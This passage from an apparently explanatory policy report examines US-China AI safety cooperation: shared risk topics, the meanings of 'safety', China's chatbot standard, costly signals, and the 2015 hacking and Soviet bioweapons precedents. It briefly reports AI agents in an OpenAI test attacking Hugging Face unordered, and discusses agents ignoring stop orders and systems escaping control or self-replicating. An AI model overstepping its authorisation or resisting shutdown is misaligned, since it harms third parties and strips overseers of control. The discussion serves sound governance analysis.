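The usual historical example is permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues write that the United States shared basic designs for them with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Americans were safer if a Soviet officer could not start a nuclear war on his own, whether or not Moscow gave them anything in exchange.

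The phrase "basic designs" may overstate what the Americans shared. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) say more cautiously that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety and security to prevent unintended detonations. They cite a study of such transfers by Jeffrey Ding, one of their co-authors. Bucknall and colleagues themselves say that early locks were simple enough to explain without compromising sensitive weapons information. That sounds more like telling the Soviets how a lock works than giving them finished devices. An explanation makes the country that gives it safer only if the other side acts on it.

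The recipient was also the Soviet Union, so the case is weak evidence of how Washington would treat China. A closer precedent, and a less encouraging one, is the joint centre for nuclear security that the United States and China opened outside Beijing in 2016. Strategic competition has since derailed official work on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear dangers, though experts from the two countries still met at the centre in July 2026. One government can explain a lock once, whatever the state of relations, but a joint centre needs both governments to keep taking part.

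Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an AI equivalent of the lock on a nuclear warhead would be a technique that reliably makes a system less likely to copy or improve itself without human approval. The inventor would want its rivals to use the technique, provided that sharing it revealed nothing sensitive. But many AI safety techniques work by changing how a model is trained, so they may be harder to explain without revealing how to build a better model than a lock is to explain without describing the warhead. The precedent fits best where the knowledge is simple and separate from model building, such as a warning that a certain test environment has a flaw.

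### Which topics qualify

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for topics that worry both China and the United States. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards, company white papers and the papers companies publish with new models. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people. Researchers who read both languages went through the documents line by line and sorted 430 passages by risk or governance method.

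Two of the authors then independently graded the overlap on each subject and settled their disagreements by discussion. They called it strong if most or all of the passages agreed, moderate if there was some agreement alongside important differences, and weak if the two countries mostly had different views or priorities. These are their main results:

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
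| Strong | Users not knowing how a system works; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing interested parties together |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; models that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data or computing; liability; trial schemes |

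The strong agreement is mostly about harms that stay within one country. Both governments want reliable AI products, but an unreliable product in one country rarely hurts people in the other. The overlap was only moderate on "dangerous capabilities" that could cause harm across borders, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. One Chinese standards committee included the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons in a 2024 standard, then removed it from a later draft. Siddiqui and colleagues found some Chinese concern about systems that escape human control, but much more American concern.

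A shared worry can also set two countries against each other. Both American and Chinese authors wrote about the theft of model weights, but each country has reason to suspect the other of being the thief. Siddiqui and colleagues propose that the governments instead talk about skilled criminals and other non-state thieves, where the two countries' interests do match. They also admit that common ground on a topic doesn't prove it is the most valuable one to discuss.

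There are two other reasons for some caution about the grades. The researchers give no statistics on how consistently they sorted the passages, and the American and Chinese documents come from different kinds of sources. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded, features heavily. Of the 241 Chinese passages, 115 came from companies. So the comparison is partly between what the White House wrote in 2023 and what companies such as Alibaba and Tencent wrote.

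Chinese policy has also changed. On 14 September 2026 the authorities released version 3.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework, warning that AI could make cyberattacks more sophisticated and easier to scale, and stressing the need to watch for progress that goes beyond human control, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. The 2024 grades may therefore understate how much the two countries now worry about the same serious risks.

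The thirteen specialists in Kimmel's poll rated each of his twelve topics from 1 to 5, once for feasibility and once for importance to reducing serious risks. They broadly agreed that the topics were valuable but differed over how far talks could get.

Four topics came out ahead when Kimmel combined the two ratings:

- the risk that current or soon-to-arrive models help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
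- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk

Kimmel thinks the first three did well because specialists can discuss them technically and the two governments' interests generally align. In the example, a country gains little by being the only one that knows how to stop a terrorist from getting a recipe for a pathogen. It also risks little by telling a rival which requests its models should refuse, as long as it leaves out the recipe.

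Using AI to repair flaws in open-source software is a harder case. The former officials were relatively optimistic about it, but it is not among the top four, and Kimmel notes that it would require close cooperation. Until a flaw is repaired, anyone who knows about it can use it to attack. A country that reports the flaws it finds while its partner keeps its own secret could lose much more than 0.2.

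The exact order of the topics deserves little weight, because if one of the seven former officials had changed a rating by two points, their average would have moved by almost 0.3. The poll also leaves out people who avoided talks with China because they thought them a waste of time. Kimmel took some of the topics from the study by Siddiqui and colleagues, so his results are not fully independent support for theirs. Still, cooperation against misuse by terrorists and criminals looks promising in both the poll and the study.

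### Whether either government would slow down

Slowing AI development is the topic that comes closest to the choice between restraint and racing. Both governments had to take a position on it in the autumn of 2026. After Amodei published his essay, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI said they agreed with him. On 14 September, a reporter asked Guo for China's view. He replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance, and called for AI's "open and inclusive development", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

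Guo did not explicitly refuse to slow down. The next day he said countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control. But he offered no Chinese restraint in return for American restraint, and senior executives at Chinese AI companies have generally not called for a slowdown either, Mint reports.

Trump was more direct, playing down the calls for a slowdown on 13 September and saying "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Castillo and Chan. In his November speech to the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he widened his opposition from global regulation to "anything to control or stifle SI", his term for AI, and added, "we won't allow that to happen" (News, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). He also said the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

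If Trump means what he says about winning, he sees the version of the game in which racing alone is worth 5. He would then have no reason to hold back, even if Xi could prove that China was doing so. Amodei disagrees with him largely about that number, because he fears that hurried development could produce systems that nobody controls, including the company that built them. A lead is worth less if it may also harm the country that holds it. No one can measure this risk well yet. A serious accident at a leading American laboratory might persuade more US officials than any promise from the Chinese government.

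China's payoffs are probably different again, because it is behind. Amodei would combine a slowdown with continued chip controls, and the state-run Global Times called his essay an attempt to curb China's AI development. The newspaper has an interest in saying so, but the complaint has some substance. If both countries slow down while one keeps the better chips, the other may be agreeing to stay second. Suppose this makes joint restraint worth only 2.5 to China instead of 4, and the other numbers stay as in the first table. China then does better by racing whether the Americans hold back (3 against 2.5) or race (2 against 0), so it would refuse joint restraint even if it fully trusted them.

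Neither Washington nor Beijing has so far described a slowdown it would accept, and judging by their public statements, reassurance alone is unlikely to produce one. Washington would have to see less value in winning, and Beijing would need terms that did not fix its place behind the United States. Both governments may, however, be exaggerating in public to please voters or to bargain.

Neither government has ruled out the less demanding kinds of cooperation. On the day of his speech, Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence" when he met Xi, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's account as reported in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). That account describes no specific safety mechanism. But a president who wants to win can warn a rival about a runaway agent, or compare methods for keeping models from helping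 terrorists, because neither requires him to slow down.

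## What each side means by safety

Suppose the American and Chinese governments sign an agreement that developers should test their models for safety before release. An American company could comply by checking whether its new model helps people make a pathogen, and a Chinese company could comply by checking whether its model encourages separatism. The Americans would still not know whether the Chinese model helps with pathogens.

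Kimmel warns that an agreement means little if the two countries define its terms differently. Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable" in his July speech in Shanghai. Kimmel points out that such words can mean protecting users, but also protecting a country's own technology industry and national security against foreigners.

### Three meanings of anquan

The Chinese word anquan (安全) covers both "safety" and "security". English speakers usually distinguish the two, as with a car's brakes (safety) and its locks (security). Translators have to choose between them, and their choices sometimes differ. For example, the Chinese issuers of the national standard for chatbots and similar public services gave it the English title *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated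 the same document, from the State Administration for Market Regulation, as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). CSET chose "safety" because it thought the drafters were concerned more with accidents and unforeseen problems than with sabotage.

Chinese officials also use "safety" to mean protecting the political order. One example is *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a draft standard for training data. CSET's translators explain in a note that its definition of safety includes people's physical safety, the prevention of disinformation, and the censorship of content that criticises Communist Party rule.

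The chatbot standard uses all three meanings. Companies must reduce errors in their models' answers, look for backdoors that an attacker could use, and keep out text that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published an earlier version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in 2024. In it, the committee also told companies to assess the supply chain behind their hardware and software, so anquan can even concern where a company buys its chips.

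### What a public chatbot has to pass

The standard took effect on 1 November 2025. Its drafters included DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Tsinghua University and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

A company that follows the standard starts with the training data. Before collecting text from a website, it checks a sample, and if more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", it leaves out the whole site. It filters everything it does collect. Later it samples the model's answers, and at least 90% of them must be free of the 31 risks the standard lists.

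An appendix on testing requires the company to build a bank of at least 2,000 questions and update it at least monthly. The bank needs at least 50 questions for each of 17 risks and at least 20 for each of the other 14. Those minimums total 1,130, so the company can distribute the other 870 as it likes. The company also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, so a chatbot that avoided politics altogether would fail.

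The list of risks begins with eight kinds of content that violate "core socialist values", the party's official statement of what citizens and the state should stand for. Nine kinds of discrimination come next, then five commercial offences, seven violations of other people's rights, and two kinds of poor answer in sensitive fields such as medicine. Sorting the risks by purpose instead gives roughly this result:

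| Purpose | Number of risks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing harms that safety testers in other countries also look for | 13 | Endangering someone's physical or mental health |
| Ordinary consumer and commercial protection | 13 | Using a person's likeness without permission |
| Political control | 5 | Inciting people to subvert state power |

Some of the risks could go in another row. Two of the five political risks, "false and harmful information" and anything else the law prohibits, are political mainly because the authorities decide what they cover.

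A familiar category can also cover unexpected content. Testers in most countries would want to catch the promotion of terrorism, which is one of the eight violations of core socialist values. But Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and official language, examined a set of sample questions that one of the main drafting bodies had helped write. Under those questions, academic research or public artwork could count as terrorism or extremism. The set was marketed as a supplement to the standard and isn't part of it, so it is better evidence of how one influential body interprets the list than of how every company applies it.

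The 31 risks do not include helping someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack, or loss of control. American developers start with these dangers when they write about catastrophic risk. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control. xAI organises its framework around malicious use and loss of control, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025).

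Catastrophic risks need their own, stricter test, so adding weapons to the Chinese list as a 32nd risk would not be enough. A 90% pass rate may be tolerable for defamation, but a model that gave a working recipe for a pathogen one time in ten would be a disaster.

The standard has limited legal force. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* explains that the binding regulation is a set of 2023 interim measures, which an earlier draft of the requirements was meant to support. The State Administration for Market Regulation issued the final version as a "recommended" standard, and the question bank appears in an appendix marked "for reference", although Colville describes it as a requirement. CSET doubts that the government can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so hard and release models so quickly.

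Companies still have a strong reason to comply. Colville writes that they must file a model with the Cyberspace Administration and meet its standards before they can legally launch it in China. The standard is meant to support that filing, mainly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Whether it applies therefore depends on a service's influence over the public and has little to do with how dangerous the model is. An agent that a laboratory used only for its own research would not be a public service under the standard, even if it could break into a hospital's network.

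### Whether Chinese and Western views are converging

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 is a better guide to Chinese views on catastrophe than a standard for chatbots. TC260 and China's computer emergency centre published this advisory document, which covers nearly thirty risks, in September 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists its main additions, including a category for wider social effects such as job losses and a scale of five risk levels, up to "extremely serious".

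In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) see the framework as evidence that Chinese policy is incorporating concerns about catastrophic risks. The framework's drafters warn that terrorists could use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and tell developers to keep sensitive material on these weapons out of training data. They want humans to keep the final decision, and suggest "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. They also acknowledge that criminals could use open-weight models maliciously, but their only remedy is better assessment of the flaws that allow this.

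Colville thinks that the party puts its political security first, and that Western researchers who hear the shared term "AI safety" wrongly assume that the two sides agree. He asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The responses from Z.ai's and DeepSeek's models contained praise for the government's efforts but no programmes. The response from Alibaba's model included some, along with government-sponsored ones. A single question to three models is weak evidence, but the answers are what one would expect from companies that test for threats to "national unity".

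Colville wrote before Framework 2.0 came out. He was responding partly to Singer's *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025). Singer saw a "surprising consensus" in safety pledges that Chinese companies had signed in December 2024.

The framework's wording gives each side some support. Concern about runaway AI predates 2025. The China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) reported that the first version already mentioned AI that reproduces itself, acquires resources and competes with humans for control. The passage survived a revision, which suggests that the concern was more than a passing one.

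The Chinese term for loss of control, shikong (失控), has a wider meaning in Framework 2.0 than the English phrase usually does. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) quotes the relevant passages in both languages. One describes terrorists learning to make weapons as a "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities", which American developers would normally call misuse. Another recommends filters to ensure "the controllability, compliance, and safety of generated content", which a company could apply to information about pathogens or to discussion of Taiwan.

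The glossary also shows how an obligation can change in translation. Its English text states that developers "will be required" to test regularly for a potential loss of control. The Chinese sentence has no word for "required" and states only that developers test regularly.

Version 3.0 of the framework, from September 2026, continued in the direction Sheehan and Singer described. Yet even supporters of the change list the political aims alongside the others. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote that Framework 2.0 protects national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

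Colville and his opponents partly agree. Sheehan and Singer say that control of political content has driven China's binding AI rules and will probably continue to do so. Colville says that scientists and policymakers are right to seek dialogue about catastrophic risks. They mainly differ over how much the framework's new language matters. Sheehan and Singer argue that the framework is aimed at Chinese officials and developers, citing its launch at a domestic cybersecurity event and the technical standards that soon followed its first version. However, the finished standards they mention concern the labelling of AI-generated content, which has little to do with weapons or runaway systems.

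Colville has the better evidence on priorities. Chinese standards set question quotas and a pass mark for political content, while guidance on weapons and loss of control has mostly been advisory. Sheehan and Singer are right that Chinese policy documents now treat catastrophic risks as real, and a standard with a pass mark for refusing to help with weapons would strengthen their case more than another framework could. The two countries can cooperate without ranking risks in the same order, because a government that worries most about dissent can still want to keep terrorists from making a pathogen.

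### American meanings shift too

American and British officials have also changed their vocabulary. The US AI Safety Institute is now CAISI, whose name refers to "standards" and "innovation" instead of "safety". Britain's institute replaced "safety" with "security". Their work has not necessarily changed, since the two bodies' joint test of Kimi K3 dealt with a danger that most people would call a safety problem. But CAISI also has the task of advancing American leadership in AI, so a Chinese official could reasonably wonder which purpose a particular test serves.

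Export controls add to the confusion about what safety means. Amodei defends them as protection against a dangerous Chinese lead, and Bessent defends the American lead in similar terms. Kimmel writes that some American policymakers see China itself as the top AI safety risk. He also cites an article in which Chinese state media accused the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

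The safety argument for the controls is serious. A laboratory with fewer chips will probably take longer to build a dangerous model, which gives others time to prepare. But the controls also help American companies and the American military stay ahead. When an American official calls them a safety measure, "safety" could therefore mean fewer accidents or a weaker rival, and a Chinese reader has much the same difficulty interpreting it as an American reading about anquan.

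### A drafting test

In their 2015 promise against commercial hacking, the US and China ruled out only theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to companies. Kimmel observes that neither government trusted the other to judge intent. A government accused of breaking the promise could admit the intrusion but deny that it was meant to help companies.

A drafter can reduce this problem by replacing the word "safe" with the event to prevent and the measurement that would show whether it had happened or was likely to. Then the two sides can see whether they still agree. "AI should remain under human control" is a good sentence to try, since Xi has said nearly the same thing and few Americans would object. It could mean any of these:

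| Event to prevent | Possible measurement | Would both sides agree? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent keeps running after its operator tells it to stop | How often the agent stops within ten seconds of a surprise order | Probably |
| An agent enters a computer system without its operator's authorisation | Network logs, compared with a list of permitted systems | Probably, for commercial laboratories |
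| A terrorist learns from a model how to make a biological weapon | How many of a fixed set of dangerous requests the model refuses | On the event, yes; on testing open-weight models, perhaps not |
| A weapon attacks a target that no human approved | Records of who approved each target, and how long they took | Perhaps on the event, but hardly on sharing the records |
| A chatbot gives a politically forbidden answer | How many sampled answers are free of the 31 risks | No |

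The stop order is the most promising version. It fits both the "one-click control" in Framework 2.0 and the definition of loss of control in *Safety Security Framework* (2025), which is that humans can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Compliance is also easy to measure. If an agent obeyed all 300 stop orders in a test, testers could be about 95% confident that it would disobey fewer than one in a hundred under the same conditions.

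"Control" would still need a definition. Li Qiang, who wrote the Tsinghua CISS glossary entry, found no established Chinese definition of losing control of AI and suggested borrowing two tests from international law. A state has "overall control" of an armed group if it supports the group and helps organise or plan its military actions. It has "effective control" of a particular act only if it directly ordered that act. By analogy, OpenAI arguably had overall control of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, because it was running them in a test, but it did not have effective control of the attack, because nobody had ordered it. The two governments could therefore both sign the sentence about human control and still disagree about whether that incident violated it.

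The two sides would also have to decide how serious a failure must be to count as loss of control. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, distinguishes "deviation" from the more serious "bounded" and "strict" loss of control.

Some experts have already agreed on more specific wording. In April 2026, Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, met in London and signed a statement about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. They warned that non-state attackers with limited skills could master some state-level hacking methods within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). But a statement by scientists does not commit any government to preventing such attacks or misuse.

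Governments sometimes choose vague wording because it is all that both will sign. The drafting test can't resolve the underlying disagreement, but it reveals it before the signing, when negotiators can still drop the disputed part and keep the rest. The Lima statement of 2024 passes half of the test. It names the decision that humans must keep but includes no measurement, and neither country is likely to open its nuclear launch procedures to the other to provide one.

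## How much a stated goal is worth as evidence

A government can word a promise precisely and still not mean it. If the United States and China both promised that their AI agents would obey stop orders, each would have to decide how far to treat the other's signature as evidence that it intended to comply.

A statement is evidence of sincerity only if an insincere party would be less likely to make it. When Xi says that AI must stay under human control, listeners learn little about his intentions, because a leader who planned to hand decisions to machines would have good reason to say the same. Beijing would learn just as little from an American president's promise never to use superior AI to threaten China's survival.

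Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could make that second promise believable. They describe private diplomatic assurances as a standard example of "cheap talk", meaning statements so easy to make that they provide little evidence of commitment. But they think that if American officials stressed the same peaceful aims for years, a rival could reasonably become a little less worried.

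A costly signal is an act that a sincere party would find worthwhile and an insincere party usually would not. As Yoder (2026) explains in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, the signal has to be costly to a dishonest sender, but it need not cost a sincere one anything. Suppose a laboratory deposits $1 billion with a neutral bank and forfeits the money if it releases a model that ignores stop orders. A laboratory that means to keep its word expects to get the money back, while one that means to break it expects to lose the deposit.

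### From even odds to 53% or 80%

Suppose a government thinks its partner is as likely to be sincere as not. The partner can sign a pledge and can also take a step that requires a sacrifice. The percentages in the two middle columns below are invented, since nobody has measured them for any real government, and the last column is calculated from them.

| What the partner does | Sincere parties who would do this | Insincere parties who would do this | Chance that the partner is sincere |
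|---|---|---|---|
| Signs the pledge | 95% | 85% | 53% |
| Refuses to sign | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Takes the costly step | 60% | 15% | 80% |
| Does not take it | 40% | 85% | 32% |

You can check the last column by imagining 100 sincere partners and 100 insincere ones. Of these, 95 sincere and 85 insincere partners sign the pledge, so 53% of the 180 signatories are sincere. Of the 75 partners that take the costly step, 60 are sincere, or 80%. Of the 125 that don't, 40 are sincere, or 32%.

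Signing a pledge barely changes the odds that a partner is sincere, because nearly everyone signs. A refusal would be revealing for the same reason. It would take thirteen independent pledges to provide as much evidence as the step that requires a real sacrifice. Thirteen speeches by the same foreign ministry are not independent, because a ministry that is willing to mislead once will usually do so again.

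How much this matters depends on what the government wants to do. If sincere partners hold back and insincere ones race, a pledge leaves the chance that the partner will hold back below the two-thirds that made restraint worthwhile in the earlier example, while the costly step raises it above two-thirds. Sharing a safety finding needed a chance of only one in six, so a government could do that even if its partner had declined to take the costly step. The government's initial estimate also matters. If it started with a 10% chance that its partner was sincere, the costly step would raise that to only 31%.

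In the table, 40% of sincere parties don't take the costly step. Yoder gives a reason to expect this. A country that cuts its army to reassure one neighbour is also weaker against the others, so even a peaceful government may refuse to make the cuts. Refusing then makes it look more like an aggressive government.

The 15% is the most doubtful of the invented numbers, because it depends on what an insincere party could gain by pretending. CSET, in a 2023 brief, sorts costly signals in AI into four kinds:

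- **Tying hands:** the sender pays only if it breaks its word, for example in lost reputation after a public commitment to test its models.
- **Sunk costs:** it pays at the start, for example by building a large testing centre.
- **Installment costs:** it pays later, for example by keeping account of the chips in its data centres.
- **Reducible costs:** it pays at the start but can earn the money back through its later conduct, as with the laboratory's deposit.

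Patell and Guest doubt that sunk or installment costs would work as evidence of sincerity if one country were about to gain overwhelming power through AI. An aggressive government would gladly pay for a testing centre if that kept its rivals quiet until it could dominate them. It would gain more from their patience than a restrained government would. If 60% of insincere parties took the costly step, the same share as sincere ones, the probability that a party taking it was sincere would stay at 50%.

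Tying hands has a different weakness in their view, since American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival. They think reducible costs are more promising, but governments have little experience with them and the deposit might have to be enormous. These objections apply mainly to their extreme case. A government has much less to gain by cheating on a promise to test whether models help terrorists, so an ordinary penalty might deter it.

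### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

Xi and President Obama announced the promise against commercial hacking on 25 September 2015, during Xi's state visit to Washington. Neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, with the intent of giving companies a competitive advantage (White House, *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States*, 2015). The governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, to hold ministerial talks twice a year and to set up a hotline for disputes about those requests. The promise did not cover spying for military or political purposes.

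China made this promise under pressure. American prosecutors had charged five Chinese army officers with commercial hacking in May 2014, and a week before the visit Obama said he was preparing measures that would put "significant strains" on the relationship. A government facing sanctions would very probably have made the same promise even if it didn't intend to keep it.

FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) reviewed 72 groups that the American security company suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. FireEye counted more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). American security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its promise, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016).

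FireEye had no commercial reason to play down Chinese hacking, because it earned money cleaning up after attacks. That year the company cut its revenue forecast by more than $60 million, partly because these cleanup jobs had become smaller and shorter, according to IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs*.

But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye's count for the months just before the agreement was fewer than 30 (McClatchy 2018), so more than half of the fall from April 2014 came before Xi's promise.

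There are several other explanations for it:

- **Punishment.** The fall began soon after the charges against the five officers, and the threat of sanctions followed in 2015.
- **Army reform.** Xi was bringing the army's hackers under central control and stopping officers from using state resources for their own purposes. This could also explain why intrusions fell across the United States and 25 other countries taken together.
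- **Exposure.** Security companies had been publishing the hackers' methods since 2013, and at least one group replaced many of its tools after a report exposed one of them.
- **New targets.** A researcher at the Russian security company Kaspersky told Reuters (2016) that one group seemed to have ended its attacks on American energy companies and turned to government targets in Russia and other former Soviet republics.
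- **Concealment.** An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations raises the possibility that Beijing never meant to stop and only wanted to avoid getting caught.

FireEye thought a mixture of reform, exposure and American pressure best explained the fall in intrusions, and treated the agreement as one event among many. That seems right, though the promise may still have had some effect. Intrusions kept falling after September 2015, and Beijing may have started cutting back earlier because it expected an agreement.

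The improvement didn't last. In March 2018 the Office of the US Trade Representative found that Chinese intrusions to obtain valuable business information were "unreasonable" and burdened American commerce, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tricks of the Trade*. CyberScoop's *Trump administration says China broke Obama-Xi hacking agreement* notes that the office's investigators described multiple cases from after the agreement but gave no specifics. In November the office reported that the theft had become more frequent and sophisticated since March, according to FreightWaves' *USTR*.

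The trade office was building a case for tariffs, so its findings deserve some caution. Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency is a more reliable source because he also acknowledged evidence in China's favour. In November 2018 he said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement but that attacks had fallen "dramatically" since 2015, Reuters reported. According to MeriTalk, he said China's behaviour had worsened gradually over the previous year.

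Proving a violation was hard even when investigators could watch the hackers. FireEye saw one group enter an American software company's network in 2012, return in 2014 to package files on navigation projects, and view files on the same project in early 2016. Navigation software has both military and commercial uses. FireEye wrote that it could not say which purpose the hackers had without knowing who eventually used such data.

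The words "knowingly support" created a similar difficulty. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, American prosecutors accused hackers of breaking into Trimble, which develops satellite positioning technology, for "commercial advantage and private financial gain". If the hackers worked for private gain, Beijing could say it had not knowingly supported them. Bloomberg reported that Joyce blamed the resurgence on people based in China and only sometimes on the government. Kimmel calls the agreement unenforceable, and he is right about this wording.

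### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a large secret weapons programme that violated it. The treaty banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but allowed defensive research. It provided for no inspections. A government that suspected another of breaking the treaty could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

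Soviet leaders had probably decided to break the Biological Weapons Convention before they signed it in 1972. Between 1969 and 1971, they secretly decided to develop a new generation of weapons through genetic engineering, according to a summary of Zilinskas (2016) in *Biological Weapons in Soviet Union*. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* reports that Western intelligence agencies missed the programme until late 1979.

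They learned of it through an accident in April 1979, when maintenance workers at a military compound in Sverdlovsk failed to replace a vent filter and anthrax spores drifted over the neighbourhood. At least 68 people died, according to Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on tainted meat.

A Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt published the first report in October. American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted messages from the spring and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound. Washington confronted Moscow in March 1980. The Soviet news agency replied with an article called "A Germ of Lying", and the authorities kept foreign investigators out of the city for the next twelve years.

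Some able people believed the tainted-meat story. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long supported a ban on biological weapons, to examine the evidence. He was sceptical of the American account, which relied mostly on second-hand reports from Soviet doctors. The same intelligence agencies had accused Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and that accusation turned out to be unsubstantiated. In 1988, Meselson arranged for Soviet scientists to present their version in the United States, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

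Defectors then revealed the scale of the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik left in 1989, followed in 1992 by Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, the organisation that ran much of the work. Their accounts showed that the programme was larger than even the Reagan administration had alleged. One factory in Kazakhstan, which the Soviet government set up after the accident, could make an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days.

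In February 1992, after the Soviet collapse, Russian president Boris Yeltsin told President Bush that the accusations were true. Meselson's team visited Sverdlovsk that June and again the next year. They examined tissue from the victims and found that nearly all the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the compound. In 1994, Meselson published his conclusion that the spores had come from the compound. He estimated that less than a gram had been released, which left open the possibility of legal defensive research, while American analysts thought it was pounds. So even after the admission, experts disagreed about the purpose of the work at the compound.

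Other governments took seven years to suspect that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention, and Moscow took twenty to admit it. The violation came to light through an anthrax leak caused by a missing filter, two defectors and the fall of the Soviet state. None of these came from the treaty, and governments cannot count on similar luck with the next one.

### Four ways a stated goal can mislead

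If the secret decision really came first, the Soviet Union's signature was a deception. But a government can also act against a goal it stated sincerely.

A partner may sincerely hold a goal and still act against it when another goal matters more. China's leaders may have wanted to end the quarrel with Washington over hacking and also wanted their chip industry to catch up. In April and May 2016, FireEye saw three groups break into four companies that made semiconductors or the chemicals for them. It saw no theft in those cases, but the temptation to steal would have been greatest for chip technology.

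The person who states a goal may also lack authority over the people who would have to carry it out. Wampler and Blanton quote Yeltsin's account of what happened after Sverdlovsk, where he had been the local party chief. He said that the head of the KGB telephoned the defence minister and ordered the production facilities scrapped, but that the laboratories moved to another region. Yeltsin had an interest in blaming others, though his account fits his own experience as president. He ordered an end to offensive research in April 1992, but historians quoted in *Soviet biological weapons program* write that his decree "was, however, not obeyed". Similarly, FireEye often could not tell how far the Chinese state directed the country's hackers, who included soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals.

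Patell and Guest warn that a government's goals can also change when new people take office, or when the same people find that they can now dominate. The State Department post created to run the AI channel with China, for example, disappeared after one election. Yoder points out that a rising power has reason to cooperate while it is weak, whatever its goals. Americans in the early 2000s could therefore learn little from China's good behaviour about how a stronger China would act.

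From outside, all four can look like the same broken promise. This is the evidence that would help to tell them apart:

| What went wrong | What an investigator would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Deception | Orders, budgets or buildings for the forbidden work that date from before the promise, and a cover story ready for use |
| A stronger aim won | Good compliance where it cost little, with breaches concentrated in the industries or weapons the government wanted most |
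| The speaker lacked authority | Some agencies complying while others did not, and leaders who punished the offenders once they found out |
| The goal changed | Real compliance at first, then a break after a new leader, a new doctrine or a large gain in power |

In the Soviet case, the early decision points to deception of other countries, and the disobeyed orders point to leaders who could not control their own military. The evidence on the 2015 promise is more mixed. The uneven behaviour of the hacking groups suggests weak control, while the gradual erosion that Joyce described suggests that Beijing's priorities changed. By 2018 the two countries were also in a trade dispute, which gave Beijing less reason to keep its word. Only internal Chinese records could show whether Beijing intended to keep the promise when it made it, and none are public.

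The right response depends on why a partner's stated goal might be unreliable. If the partner is lying, more meetings with its diplomats won't help. If its diplomats are honest but powerless, the other side needs a commitment from the army or the companies that do the AI work. If the partner is sincere but has a stronger, conflicting goal, a penalty for abandoning the stated one might help. If its goals may change, governments could make a short agreement that they have to renew, and avoid giving away anything they couldn't take back.

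### What a promise is still good for

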